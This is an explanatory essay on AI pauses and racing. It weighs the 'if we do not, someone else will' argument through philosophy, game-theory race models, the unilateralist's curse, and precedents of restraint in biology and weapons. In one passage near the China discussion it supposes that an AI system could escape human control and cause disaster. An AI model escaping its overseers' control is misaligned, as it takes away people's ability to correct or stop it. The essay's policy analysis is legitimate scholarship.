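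A pause might also never end. *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* notes that scientists lifted their 1974 moratorium on recombinant DNA research, while bans on human cloning may last indefinitely. In the example of the company with a possibly flawed model, a permanent pause would bring neither benefit nor harm. With perfect tests, waiting would still be better unless the chance of a permanent pause exceeded about 51%. If the tests found only half of all flaws, that limit would fall to 29%.

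Finally, a less careful rival might overtake the company or country that slows down. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models a leader that pauses alone while its rival is six months behind, and assumes the rival needs about 12 months to catch up. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese laboratories are six to seven months behind American ones and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't learn from the American ones. An American slowdown would therefore slow Chinese laboratories too. On these estimates, the United States could probably pause alone for several months without being overtaken, but the many years that Lifland wants would probably require China's agreement, as he accepts.

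## "If we do not, someone else will"

Some people who fear a less careful rival conclude that holding back is pointless because the rival will do the same thing anyway. This replaceability argument predates AI companies, and philosophers first examined it closely in the case of weapons scientists.

### George and the weapons laboratory

The philosopher Bernard Williams, in *Against Utilitarianism*, describes George, who has just finished a doctorate in chemistry and can't find a job. His health is poor, his wife has to work, and the strain is harming their small children. An older chemist can get him a decently paid job in a laboratory that studies chemical warfare. George says no because he objects to chemical warfare. The older man answers that the work will continue without him, and that the job will certainly go to another young chemist who has no such scruples and will probably pursue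 the research with more zeal.

Utilitarians, who judge acts by the total good and harm they lead to, would tell George to accept, because his family would be better off and the research would go more slowly. Williams objected that this ignores the idea that each of us is specially responsible for what we do ourselves, as opposed to what other people do. He was attacking the utilitarian doctrine of "negative responsibility", which makes people answerable even for things that others do, as Pomona College's *Utilitarianism and Integrity* (2021) explains.

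The older chemist makes two claims, and AI developers use both. The first is that someone else would do the work anyway, so refusing achieves nothing. A company argues this when it expects a rival to release a similar model next month. The second is that the replacement would be worse, so refusing does harm. A company reasons this way when it wants careful developers to stay ahead. The second claim is stronger if it is true, but it needs more evidence. George would have to work slowly for years under an employer who wants results, and a careful company would have to stay careful under the same pressures that make its rivals careless.

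### When an act makes no difference

In *It makes no difference whether or not I do it*, Jonathan Glover (1975) discusses a scientist in much the same position as George. He notes that if the excuse works for weapons research, it works for almost any wrong act, because somebody will always take a job as a hired killer or a police torturer.

Glover separates the claim that an act makes only a tiny difference from the claim that it makes none. To test the first, he imagines 100 armed bandits who raid a village where 100 people are eating lunch. Each bandit takes one villager's bowl of 100 beans. A week later the bandits have moral doubts, so each takes a single bean from every bowl instead. No villager could notice the loss of one bean, but the whole village goes hungry again. Glover concludes that when harm is a matter of degree, each person who contributes is responsible for a share of it,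 however small. If 50 companies each release a chatbot that makes email fraud slightly easier, and the number of victims doubles, no company can excuse itself by saying its own chatbot made no noticeable difference.

The claim that an act makes no difference at all is harder to answer. Glover doesn't think it helps to ask, as people often do, what would happen if everyone did the same. Following the philosopher David Lyons, he points out that a full description of the scientist's act must include that an equally qualified person will take the job if the scientist refuses. If everyone in exactly that position accepted, the result would be no worse than if the scientist alone did. Leaving out what others will do can lead to terrible advice. A country that relies on deterrence might disarm because it would be good if every country did, and its enemies might then destroy it.

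Glover puts more weight on side effects. A scientist who refuses can look for more useful research, which the person who replaces him might never have done. His refusal may make weapons work slightly less respectable among colleagues, and he can campaign against it without looking like a hypocrite. Some side effects build on themselves, in what Glover calls spirals. For example, when some people stop buying a currency, others lose confidence in it and stop too.

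Glover admits that side effects don't always settle the matter. An obscure scientist with a large family and no other prospects might do more good by accepting the job. Williams is even more doubtful about relying on side effects. He thinks George is too little known to set an example and that other chemists have probably made up their minds already.

A leading AI company is much better placed than George to start a spiral, because its rivals, customers and potential recruits watch what it does. Amodei says that he asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice attracted them to Anthropic. After a few have done so, he says, those companies nearly always become much more interested in the practice. He calls this effect a "Race to the Top". This is a chief executive's account of his own company's influence, so it needs outside confirmation, but the mechanism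 is plausible. He also acknowledges that this approach works best for the company in the lead, and that being in the lead speeds up the whole field. A company that holds back long enough to fall behind may therefore lose some of its power to persuade others.

### The factual premise and the moral premise

Written out for an AI company, the replaceability argument goes like this:

1. If we do not release this model, someone else will release an equally dangerous one just as soon.
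2. So holding back would not change the outcome.
3. If holding back would not change the outcome, we may release the model.
4. So we may release it.

The first step is a factual premise, which holds only if a rival would release a similar model just as soon and with as few safeguards. In the earlier example, a manufacturer could repair the software of 50 hospitals a week, so if a rival released its model eight weeks later, there would be time to protect all 400. A rival might also offer its model only to known customers, with good filters, when the first company had planned to publish the weights. Even if the rival's release were identical, the first company may still bear some responsibility, because two dangerous models can do more damage than one. For example, criminals who lose access to one can switch to the other.

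The third step is the moral premise that releasing a model isn't wrong if holding it back would change nothing. Suppose two companies each have a model that would let criminals shut down hospitals, and each would release it even if the other didn't. Both release, and criminals shut down the hospitals. Each company can truthfully say that holding back alone would have changed nothing, so if the premise were correct, neither would have done anything wrong. Some strict consequentialists accept that result and blame only the companies' failure to agree to hold back. Most people would think both companies had acted wrongly, just as they would blame a hired killer even if someone else would have taken the job.

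The moral premise still has some force when refusing would hurt innocent people and achieve nothing. George's children, for example, are a real reason for him to take the job. But if a company dismisses the deaths its model would cause because a rival's model would have caused them anyway, it can't take credit for the lives its model would save. Patients who could get the same treatment from a rival's model next week gain almost nothing from this company's release. If the model is replaceable, the main remaining reason to release it is the company's own income.

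### Two kinds of competition

A rival's decision to release a model may depend on what it expects our company to do. Suppose our company and a rival each decide whether to release a model or hold it back, without knowing the other's choice. In each cell of the tables, the first number is the value of the outcome to us and the second is its value to our rival.

In a prisoner's dilemma, going ahead always pays:

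| | Rival holds | Rival goes ahead |
|---|---|---|
| We hold | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| We go ahead | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the rival holds, we get 4 by going ahead and 3 by holding. If the rival goes ahead, we get 1 by going ahead and 0 by holding. Going ahead is worth one point more in both cases, so both companies do it and get 1 each, although they would have got 3 each if both had held.

An assurance game differs in only two of the values, because winning alone is now worth less to each company than holding together:

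| | Rival holds | Rival goes ahead |
|---|---|---|
| We hold | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| We go ahead | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Here the best choice depends on how much we trust the rival to hold. If the rival holds with probability *p*, holding is worth 4*p* to us on average, and going ahead is worth 3*p* + (1 − *p*), or 2*p* + 1. Holding is better when *p* is more than one half. Two companies that both want to hold may still race if each thinks the other will probably go ahead.

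A company that is confident its rival is holding will go ahead in a prisoner's dilemma but hold in an assurance game, so what it does in that situation helps show which game it is playing. Racing doesn't show this, because distrustful companies race in both games. Support for a binding law doesn't either, because in both tables each company prefers holding together to racing. Reliable inspection is enough in an assurance game, whereas companies in a prisoner's dilemma need a penalty worth more than one point. Some companies have made safety promises with clauses that release them if a rival goes ahead. Such a clause makes sense in an assurance game, but a company in a prisoner's dilemma could also write one if it expected its rival to move first.

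In August 2026 OpenAI paused some work on its models over safety concerns. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* reports that Anthropic had said a few days earlier it didn't need to pause if it followed its own safeguards. On either table, a company that expects its rival to go on should go on too, because holding alone is the worst result. OpenAI paused anyway, so the tables leave out something that mattered to it. Andrew Freedman, who heads the non-profit Fathom, told Axios that more of OpenAI's researchers would have left without a pause. A company may also fear what its own model would do to it, whatever its rivals do. But OpenAI stopped only some of its work, and Freedman thought market pressure would affect how long such efforts lasted.

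Two studies used a game in which each player chooses safe or unsafe development in every round. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) gives the rules. A safe move advances a company by 1 step and an unsafe move by 1.5, but unsafe moves also raise the company's own risk of a setback. The race ends after a number of rounds that the players don't know, and the leader wins a prize. Within a single round, an unsafe move always earns 1.4 points more than a safe one. Two unsafe players also earn more per round than two safe ones, so any reason for caution comes from the risk of a setback.

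*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) found that players' choices depended on what their opponents did and on whether they were behind. This suggests that some unsafe behaviour is a reaction to a rival and that assurances might reduce it. The evidence is tentative because these patterns come from exploratory analyses that weren't preregistered. Setbacks in the experiment also hurt only the player who took the risk, while an AI accident could hurt everyone.

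The payoffs can change as people learn more. A company that thinks its model is harmless has a lot to gain by going ahead alone. If its tests then suggest that the model might attack other companies' systems, going ahead alone becomes less attractive, and a prisoner's dilemma could turn into an assurance game.

### More teams and more information

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) describes another model, in which several teams compete to build the first AI and each chooses a safety level from 0 to 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. If the winner's safety level is 0.8, its AI has an 80% chance of succeeding and otherwise causes a disaster.

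Two other quantities affect how much risk the teams take. Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and a maximum, *μ*, so a high *μ* means that capability matters more than cutting corners. "Enmity" measures how much a team minds losing. At 0, the team doesn't care who succeeds, and at 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

With *μ* set at 2, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

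| Teams and enmity | No team knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows every team's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 teams, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 teams, enmity 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 teams, enmity 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

The first column shows most simply why extra teams are dangerous. In this model, cutting safety slightly raises a team's chance of winning by the same amount however many rivals it has, but makes its AI more dangerous if it wins. Each team's chance of winning falls from one in two with two teams to one in five with five, so each worries less about that danger and cuts safety more.

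Information about capabilities raises the risk because teams can see when cutting corners will help. A leader that knows a rival is close behind will give up safety to stay ahead, but a team that doesn't know how capable any team is, including itself, has less reason to do so.

Both findings have exceptions. If each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a great deal, extra teams can make the race safer. With *μ* at 6 and enmity at 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from about 2% to 0.5%, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team rarely beats four others. Armstrong and colleagues also found that when skill and enmity both matter little, it can be safer for every team to know all the teams' capabilities than to know only its own.

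In the race model, it is dangerous for teams to know how capable their rivals are. This is compatible with the assurance game, where companies race because they know too little about each other, since the information that helps them there is whether their rivals are holding back. An inspector could confirm that a company has kept its promise to test an AI model without publishing how well the model performs.

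The race model assumes that teams can't stop and that one team wins everything, so its percentages aren't forecasts. A later model, *To regulate or not* (2019), also finds that larger groups are more dangerous, because they are more likely to include at least one unsafe developer, who then wins. In a long race, though, unsafe development becomes rare if developers are likely enough to get caught or suffer a disaster.

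According to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), a 2020 survey counted 72 research programmes on artificial general intelligence in 37 countries, some of them run by people who dismissed worries about safety. Most could not have afforded to train a frontier model, so the number able to compete at the frontier was much smaller.

### One mistaken developer is enough

Someone may release a dangerous model even if no developer cares about winning. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, consider a group in which everyone wants only the common good and any member can act alone. If the members judge independently, someone will act whenever the most optimistic member thinks it is right, even if all the others disagree.

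Suppose five companies each have a model that isn't safe to release, and each independently has a 10% chance of wrongly judging it safe. The chance that all five judge correctly is 0.9⁵, or about 59%, so the chance that at least one releases its model is about 41%. With ten companies it is 65%, and with twenty it is 88%.

This undermines the factual premise of the replaceability argument. When a company correctly thinks the model is dangerous, there are four other companies that could release it, and the chance that at least one of them will is only 34%. If the company releases its own model because "someone else will", it raises the chance of disaster from 34% to 100%.

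Bostrom and colleagues recommend that people in this position be less willing to act alone. They can share their evidence first, or demand stronger evidence than they would if nobody else could act. In one version of their model, the best threshold for acting is about twice as high with four decision-makers as with two. They can also follow a group decision even if they disagree with it. If the five companies took a majority vote, the chance of releasing the dangerous model would fall from 41% to just under 1%.

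These figures hold only if the companies make mistakes independently. If all five use the same faulty test, they will tend to be wrong together. If they always make the same mistakes, the chance of a release is 10% with or without a vote.

A rule that lets any one company block a release has the opposite fault. If the model is safe and each of the five companies has a 10% chance of wrongly thinking it dangerous, there is a 41% chance that at least one will block it. Majority voting protects against both mistakes.

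Conformity has a poor historical record in some fields. In an earlier draft of *The Unilateralist's Curse*, Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas (2013) conceded that their principle of conformity seems to imply that Galileo should have obeyed the Church, which they called embarrassing. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* uses the concession to argue that acting alone has usually been beneficial. But people may remember the successes better than the failures, as Bostrom and colleagues point out. Galileo's critics could also have corrected his theory later if it had been wrong, whereas nobody can recall published model weights. A closer comparison is Thomas Austin, who released a dozen or two rabbits in Australia in 1859 because he thought a few could do little harm. Their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland.

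Bostrom and colleagues also worry that conformity could make powerful groups more powerful. If the largest AI companies voted on every release, they might vote to keep out a safer newcomer. People who will never build a model may still be harmed by one, so it also matters who gets a vote.

### Face search

Google and Facebook each built software that could identify a stranger from a photograph, and neither released it. According to Fast Company Middle East, Google's Eric Schmidt said in 2011 that this was the one technology the company had developed and then judged too dangerous to release.

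The start-up Clearview AI then did it. It collected photographs from across the internet without asking the people in them, and sold police a tool for searching them by face. The New York Times reporter Kashmir Hill, who exposed the company in January 2020, told the digital-rights group EFF that she had expected to find a technical mastermind behind it but found "more of an ethical breakthrough than a technological breakthrough". Clearview had been willing to do what larger companies would not. Its database grew from 3 billion faces to 30 billion within a few years.

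Someone else did release face search, but not as soon as Google or Facebook could have. Hill's report came about nine years after Schmidt's remark. The two companies' restraint can't explain all of that delay, because recognition software was still improving and people were still putting more photographs online. But both companies already had working tools and far more users than a start-up could hope for, so a release by either would probably have spread face search much earlier.

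It is less clear whether the replacement was as bad. Clearview sells mainly to the police, while Google could have offered face search to nearly everyone with an internet connection. That difference mattered in 2020, but other companies have since opened face search engines to the public, some of them free, so anyone can now photograph a stranger and look for their name.

Lawmakers made little use of the extra years. Illinois had passed a strict law on biometric data in 2008, before Schmidt spoke. Regulators in Europe, Canada and Australia investigated Clearview and found that it had acted illegally, but only after Hill's report. The United States still had very little national law on the subject when Hill spoke to EFF.

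Facebook may have been waiting for another company to go first as much as holding back. SiliconANGLE (2023) reports from Hill's book that Facebook "could afford to bide its time until some other company broke through". It switched off its face recognition system in 2021 but kept the code. That year its technology chief, Andrew Bosworth, told staff that a tool for naming people at a dinner party was "hugely controversial" and needed a public debate, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. A company that wants someone else to take the criticism first will hold back only until someone does. Google later kept its chatbot LaMDA from general release until a rival, ChatGPT, had shown how popular a chatbot could be.

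### How much time one company can buy

When a company holds back an AI model, it delays the harm until another developer that is able and willing releases something similar. The length of the delay therefore depends on who else holds back.

If one leading American company holds back and its closest domestic rival, two months behind, goes ahead, the delay is two months. If all the leading American companies hold back, the next developers are probably Chinese, and the delay is about half a year by ChinaTalk's estimate. *Beyond the Binary* estimates that open-weight models are only a few months behind closed ones, so anyone who wants to protect the public from a capability that people can download and alter may have little longer than that.

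Two months would be enough time to repair all 400 hospitals in the earlier example. It would not be enough to develop and test a vaccine against an engineered virus, and probably not enough to pass a law.

The leader also affects the size of the gap. ChinaTalk estimates that the gap would be about twice as large if Chinese laboratories couldn't learn from American ones. Some of that learning is distillation, which requires access to the American model's answers. A company that releases a model because rivals are close behind may therefore help them stay close. If it keeps the model private, its rivals have to do more of the work themselves.

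The effect of waiting also depends on what the company stops doing. If it keeps a finished model private but goes on training the next one, it loses sales but keeps its technical lead. If it stops training, its rivals catch up. So even a company that wants to stay ahead can delay a release for longer than it can delay research.

### "China will not stop"

The national version of the replaceability argument is that an American slowdown would only let China win. Amodei gives it as one of his reasons for opposing a halt to AI development, writing that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". The argument combines the claims that China is trying to build the same thing, that it will continue whatever the United States does, that it would soon take the lead, and that a Chinese lead would be worse than the extra danger of racing.

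The first claim has good support. In 2017 the Chinese government announced a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030, and Chinese laboratories are only months behind even though the United States restricts their access to advanced chips. The third claim depends on whether the slowdown lasts longer than China's lag.

The evidence on the second claim is mixed. The Chinese government restrains its own companies when it sees a reason to. Since 2023 it has required them to pass a security assessment before they offer the public any AI service that could influence public opinion. China also signed the Bletchley Declaration on AI risks that year, and in 2024 Xi Jinping agreed with President Joe Biden that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. In September 2026 the White House took steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents.

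None of this shows that China would match an American slowdown. The rules on public services are largely about political control and don't limit how powerful a model a company may train. Declarations and hotlines require China to give up very little. But the evidence also doesn't show that China would refuse a verifiable agreement that limited both countries. Its current pace is poor evidence of what it would do under such an agreement, because in both the prisoner's dilemma and the assurance game, China keeps going as long as the United States does.

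Fear of a rival can be sincere but mistaken. The physicist Joseph Rotblat realised in 1939 that uranium could produce an explosive chain reaction, and at first he decided to tell nobody. When war broke out, he concluded that the Germans were probably working on a bomb and told colleagues in Britain. Bostrom and colleagues credit him with triggering the British bomb project, and report that he later thought he had overestimated the German threat. He had no good way to check in 1939. Governments today can learn much more about each other's large data centres, though they can't see everything inside them.

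Talk of a race can also help cause one. Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who study AI risk at Cambridge, warned in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018) that such rhetoric could do harm even without a real race, by persuading each side to cut corners on safety and by making careful public discussion harder. Both models of competition help explain why. In the assurance game, a government that would like to hold will still go ahead if its advisers convince it that the other side is less than 50% likely to hold. In the race model, with two teams that know each other's capability, raising enmity from 0.5 to 1 increases the chance of disaster from 23% to 42%.

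This is a good reason not to exaggerate, but it doesn't show whether a rival is actually racing. If China would go ahead regardless, an American government that held back for years because it disliked the rhetoric would get the worst result in either table. The fourth claim, about which outcome is worse, also has to be judged separately for each danger. Someone who mainly fears that an authoritarian government will use AI to control people has a strong reason to care who builds it first. That reason is much weaker for someone who mainly fears that nobody will be able to control the AI, because an American system that escaped control could be as disastrous as a Chinese one.

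Amodei wants the United States to seek agreement with China on safety while keeping its export controls on chips. The controls could make an American slowdown less risky by keeping China further behind. They could also convince Chinese leaders that the United States wants only to win, which would make them less likely to believe an American promise to hold back.

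## Governments and scientists who stopped

The United States gave up biological weapons in 1969 without waiting for the Soviet Union to do the same. The Soviet Union then secretly built a huge biological weapons programme, but the United States still did not resume its own. Biologists have also stopped work they were able to do, either for a few months or indefinitely.

### Biological weapons

President Richard Nixon ended the American biological weapons programme when, according to *Biological warfare* in Issues in Science and Technology, it had just reached fruition after 25 years of effort. The army had weapons that could spread lethal diseases, and others meant only to make enemy soldiers too ill to fight.

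Nixon renounced biological weapons in 1969 without needing a vote in Congress. In *Remarks Announcing Decisions on Chemical and Biological Defense Policies and Programs* (1969), he said that he had just met congressional leaders about decisions made after a National Security Council meeting the week before. Under the Council's *National Security Decision Memorandum 35* (1969), the United States would never use biological weapons, lethal or not, and would limit its research to defence, such as vaccines. The memorandum still allowed research into "offensive aspects" of biological agents where defence required it. That exception is reasonable, since nobody can design a vaccine without studying the disease, but it makes a defensive laboratory hard to tell from an offensive one.

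Nixon kept chemical weapons for retaliation and renounced only their first use. He also exempted herbicides and riot-control agents, which American forces were using in Vietnam.

The army destroyed its biological stockpile over the next three years. No foreign inspectors checked this, and the government's own checks were imperfect. In 1975 a Senate committee learned that CIA staff had kept about 11 grams of shellfish toxin, even though Nixon had extended the ban to toxins in February 1970. The country lost fairly little by stopping. The army's main research centre, Fort Detrick, gave much of its space to cancer research, and nuclear weapons could still deter a biological attack.

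The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972 and took effect in 1975, bans states from developing, producing or stockpiling biological weapons. It has no routine inspections. The Soviet Union joined and at about the same time set up Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian organisation that employed tens of thousands of people and worked largely on weapons. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and Moscow did not admit to the programme until 1992.

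Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's former deputy head, wrote in *Biohazard* (1999) that he and his colleagues had never believed Nixon and had assumed the Americans had hidden their programme. The United States had given up its weapons but had no way to prove it.

The convention therefore failed to restrain the Soviet Union, but the United States continued to hold back. It had nuclear weapons, so stopping alone did not leave it defenceless. Its situation thus differed from both games set out earlier, in which a player that holds back alone gets the worst result.

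### Recombinant DNA

In 1973 biologists learned to join DNA from different species and copy it inside bacteria. Some feared that a gut bacterium carrying genes from a tumour virus might escape and spread cancer. In July 1974 a committee led by the Stanford biochemist Paul Berg asked researchers everywhere to put off certain experiments. Russo, writing in The Scientist 25 years later, called the response remarkably swift.

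The committee had no power to enforce its request, but researchers apparently complied. Few laboratories could do the work yet, and anyone who broke the moratorium would have had to admit it to publish. The committee had also asked for a conference to decide what to do next, so researchers could expect the moratorium to be short.

About 140 people, mostly biologists, met at Asilomar in California in February 1975. *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) reports that they agreed to let most recombinant DNA research go ahead with safeguards. Laboratories would match their precautions to the estimated risk of each experiment, on four levels. These ranged from wearing laboratory coats and not eating at the bench to working behind air locks and showering on the way out. Precautions would be strictest at the start, and biologists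 would revise them as they learned more.

The participants did not have to agree on how dangerous the work was, and Berg and colleagues acknowledge that their assessments might differ. But the participants agreed to use bacteria too weak to survive outside a laboratory, which they expected to improve safety "by many orders of magnitude". They also kept part of the pause: nobody was to copy DNA from highly dangerous microbes, copy genes for toxins, or grow more than ten litres of bacteria that could make harmful products.

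The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds most American medical research, issued binding guidelines for its grant holders in June 1976. According to the encyclopedia entry *Asilomar Conference*, NIH modeled them on the conference's rules. It relaxed them within a few years, as experiments continued without causing the feared harms. Enforcement depended heavily on researchers' honesty. In 1977 a team in San Francisco used a DNA carrier that NIH had not yet certified, then said it had destroyed the results and repeated the work with an approved one.

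The moratorium delayed research by about seven months, and the guidelines slowed some projects for longer. In 1978 a Harvard team that wanted to copy the human insulin gene had to go to Porton Down, the British germ warfare establishment, for a secure enough laboratory. Its rivals, working with Genentech, built the gene from chemicals, which the rules restricted less, and succeeded first. Bacteria were producing insulin for patients by 1982, so the moratorium and guidelines can't have delayed treatment by much.

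Critics, including some who signed the 1974 request, later thought the alarm had been unnecessary, and the experiments did turn out to be much safer than feared. But a seven-month pause can be a sensible precaution even if the danger turns out to be small, especially when people use the time to design safeguards. Asilomar is a good precedent for a short pause that ends in rules, but not for renunciation, since the participants wanted to get back to work and mostly did.

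### Gain-of-function research

Gain-of-function experiments give an organism new properties. The disputed ones make a germ spread more easily or do more harm, so that researchers can learn what to look for in nature. In 2011 two teams made a bird flu virus that could pass through the air between ferrets. In January 2012 flu researchers agreed to pause such work for 60 days, but the pause lasted a year.

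In October 2014, after accidents with anthrax and other germs in federal laboratories, the US government paused new funding for experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous. It also asked researchers who already had grants for such work to stop voluntarily. The pause first affected 21 projects, and NIH later let ten of them resume. The pause ended in December 2017, when the health department began reviewing such proposals one at a time.

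Some virologists thought this research helped to predict pandemics, and others thought it might start one. The government could stop the work it funded without settling that dispute, but it could not stop work that others funded. Officials also had to decide which experiments the pause covered. In 2016 NIH agreed that a project to combine parts of bat coronaviruses in Wuhan fell outside the pause, and people still argue about that decision.

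A broader set of rules was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. The day before, President Donald Trump ordered agencies to end funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" and gave his science office 120 days to revise or replace those rules, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*. The office missed the deadline, and Bryce Nickels, a geneticist who had reviewed drafts for NIH, told Reason (2025) that there was no practical reason for the delay. The United States Government (2026) published the new policy on 20 July 2026, more than ten months late.

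The policy bans federal money for research that could seriously harm society and is likely to have any of seven results, such as making a germ spread more easily or recreating an extinct one. If an experiment might have such a result, a new independent body must review it before an agency can fund it. Researchers must state in writing whether the policy covers their work, and the review body may audit up to a quarter of the statements in which they say it does not. A researcher or university that breaks the rules can lose all federal money for the life sciences for up to five years. These checks are much stronger than those the biologists of 1974 had.

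The policy still has large gaps. The United States Government acknowledges that stopping privately funded research would take a new law. The ban also leaves out purely computational work, such as designing a germ on a computer, unless the project involves certain foreign countries or institutions.

NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) announced the change to researchers a week later, but the 2025 suspensions continue until agencies have issued guidance and set up the review system. 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese news article on the dispute over the policy, reports that 40 projects remain suspended. About half concern tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is usually treatable. To learn how the bacterium might become resistant to a new drug, for example, researchers may grow it with the drug and study the survivors. This experiment makes the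 bacterium more resistant, which is one of the seven results, but it may also help doctors keep the drug useful.

Marc Lipsitch, a Stanford epidemiologist who has long wanted stricter rules, said the policy could turn out to be too loose or too strict. The immunologist Gigi Gronvall thought it was meant to frighten people away from all research on infectious disease. A rule that covers any germ and any seriously harmful result is harder to evade than a list of viruses, but researchers may avoid useful work because they can't tell whether the rule applies.

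### Mirror bacteria

The molecules of living things have a handedness, like gloves. Proteins consist of left-handed amino acids, and DNA contains right-handed sugars. A mirror bacterium, which nobody has made, would have all of these molecules reversed. The National Academies' *Mirror Image Biology* (2026) describes the worry that such bacteria could escape the immune defences of people, animals and plants and make them ill. The viruses that normally kill bacteria would probably not recognise them either.

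On 12 December 2024, according to Noema's *The Doomsday Organism*, 38 scientists called for a halt to any attempt to create mirror bacteria and published a 299-page technical report in support. Some of the signatories were giving up their own goal. Adamala and Glass explain in *Mirror Bacteria Research Poses Significant Risks, Dozens of Scientists Warn* that they had begun work on a mirror cell around 2018. They now want no research towards mirror life unless compelling new evidence shows that the risk is acceptable. Unlike Asilomar's, their condition sets no date and leaves it to anyone who wants to go ahead to supply the evidence.

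The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror* reports that the scientists behind the warning believe nobody is now trying to make mirror bacteria. Other bodies have supported the halt:

- The World Health Organization explained in February 2026 why mirror life could do catastrophic harm, according to ECOticias' *Scientists warn about synthetic bacteria that could threaten life* (2026).
- A UNESCO bioethics committee recommended a worldwide moratorium, and two American funders, the Sloan Foundation and Renaissance Philanthropy, said they would not pay for such work, as ECOticias also reports.
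- The US policy of July 2026 counts mirror organisms as dangerous gain-of-function research, so federal agencies may not fund them.

No government had passed a law against creating them by September 2026, according to 虎嗅网, and scientists still disagreed about whether a ban was premature. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) proposes starting with an international code of conduct and voluntary commitments, which could prepare the way for binding rules.

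Researchers have given up little so far by halting. They continue to make single mirror molecules, which may be useful as drugs because the body breaks them down slowly. It is harder to decide whether to take the steps between single molecules and a mirror cell. A mirror version of the ribosome, the cell's machine for building proteins, would let chemists make long mirror proteins cheaply, but it would also be a major step towards a mirror cell.

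The halt on mirror bacteria is the weakest evidence of the four that restraint lasts. In 2024 the scientists estimated that mirror bacteria were "at least a decade away", according to The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it*, so nobody could have made one in the two years the halt has held. The test will come when a laboratory could finish making one in a few months. A UN scientific advisory board concluded in March 2026 that the ability to make mirror bacteria was growing, BBC Science Focus reports. Stopping early does mean that scientists have less to give up, because no company or laboratory depends on mirror bacteria yet.

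### How typical these cases are

All four cases are famous because somebody announced a stop. Three concern research in biology, where scientists often depend on public grants and would be among the first to catch an escaped germ. The United States played a leading part in all four. If we look for restraint only by starting from well-known announcements, we will miss attempts at restraint that failed early and projects that people quietly dropped.

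In *Paths Untaken* (2022), the legal scholar Matthijs Maas surveys technologies that people could have pursued but did not, and argues that restraint has been more common than people usually assume. It is easy to overlook, partly because people rarely commemorate weapons that were never built. But a survey like this can also count decisions that had little to do with restraint. The United States, for example, cancelled its nuclear-powered bomber in 1961 after spending about a billion dollars, by which time long-range missiles could do the same job. That was a sensible budget decision, but it is little evidence of whether a government would give up something it still wanted.

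AI Impacts, the research group where Katja Grace works, tried to exclude such cases by looking for technologies that somebody had a strong incentive to pursue. Its researcher Jeffrey Heninger studied three of them:

- geoengineering, which means deliberately cooling the climate
- nuclear power
- human challenge trials, in which researchers infect volunteers to test a vaccine

Public opposition can hold back a technology without a ban. In 2021, a Harvard team called off a balloon flight in Sweden after the Saami Council and environmental groups objected. The flight was meant to test equipment for later geoengineering experiments.

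These cases also show that restraint can be a mistake. Grace's list includes a US rule that for decades blocked trials of vaccines against group A streptococcus, a bacterium that kills about 500,000 people a year. COVID-19 was killing more than 10,000 people a day in January 2021, so if challenge trials would have brought vaccines even a month sooner, not running those trials led to a great many deaths.

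A list of cases like this can't show how often restraint succeeds, because nobody has counted the attempts. Twenty technologies that people left alone could be 20 out of 30 attempts or 20 out of 2,000. But one clear exception is enough to refute a universal claim, such as Ellul's that people necessarily use a technique once they have it. The American army is an exception, because it had biological weapons that worked, did not use them in war and then destroyed them.

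### What made restraint last

Mint's *AI has gotten away without the self-restraints that scientists employ* attributes the success of the mirror-life halt to five conditions. The field agreed that nobody could contain the harm, no commercial money had gone into the dangerous part, few people were involved, no state had staked its position on being first, and the pioneers were willing to abandon their own work. The article suggests that if any one of these had been missing, some scientists might still be pursuing mirror life. A single case can't establish that, and the older cases count against it as a general rule. The United States stopped in 1969 even though it had a 25-year programme to lose, and the 2014 pause went ahead even though virologists were divided.

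Four explanations apply more widely, and they fit the cases unevenly:

| | Biological weapons, 1969 | Recombinant DNA, 1974 | Gain-of-function, 2014 | Mirror bacteria, 2024 | Frontier AI, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Little to gain by going ahead | Partly | No | Disputed | So far | No |
| Few actors able to go ahead | No | Yes | Yes | None yet | Yes, at the frontier |
| Experts agreed on the danger | Partly | No, but they agreed on caution | No | Mostly | No |
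| A good substitute existed | Nuclear weapons | Weakened bacteria | Sometimes | Single mirror molecules | For some uses |

Nixon's decision to give up biological weapons is often explained by their low military value, since germs act slowly and can drift back over one's own troops, but this is only part of the reason. Biological weapons added little for a country that already had nuclear weapons, but they might have been worth a great deal to a country without them, so the United States had a reason not to show others how to make biological weapons. The Soviet Union also had nuclear weapons and still wanted biological ones, so having a substitute doesn't guarantee restraint.

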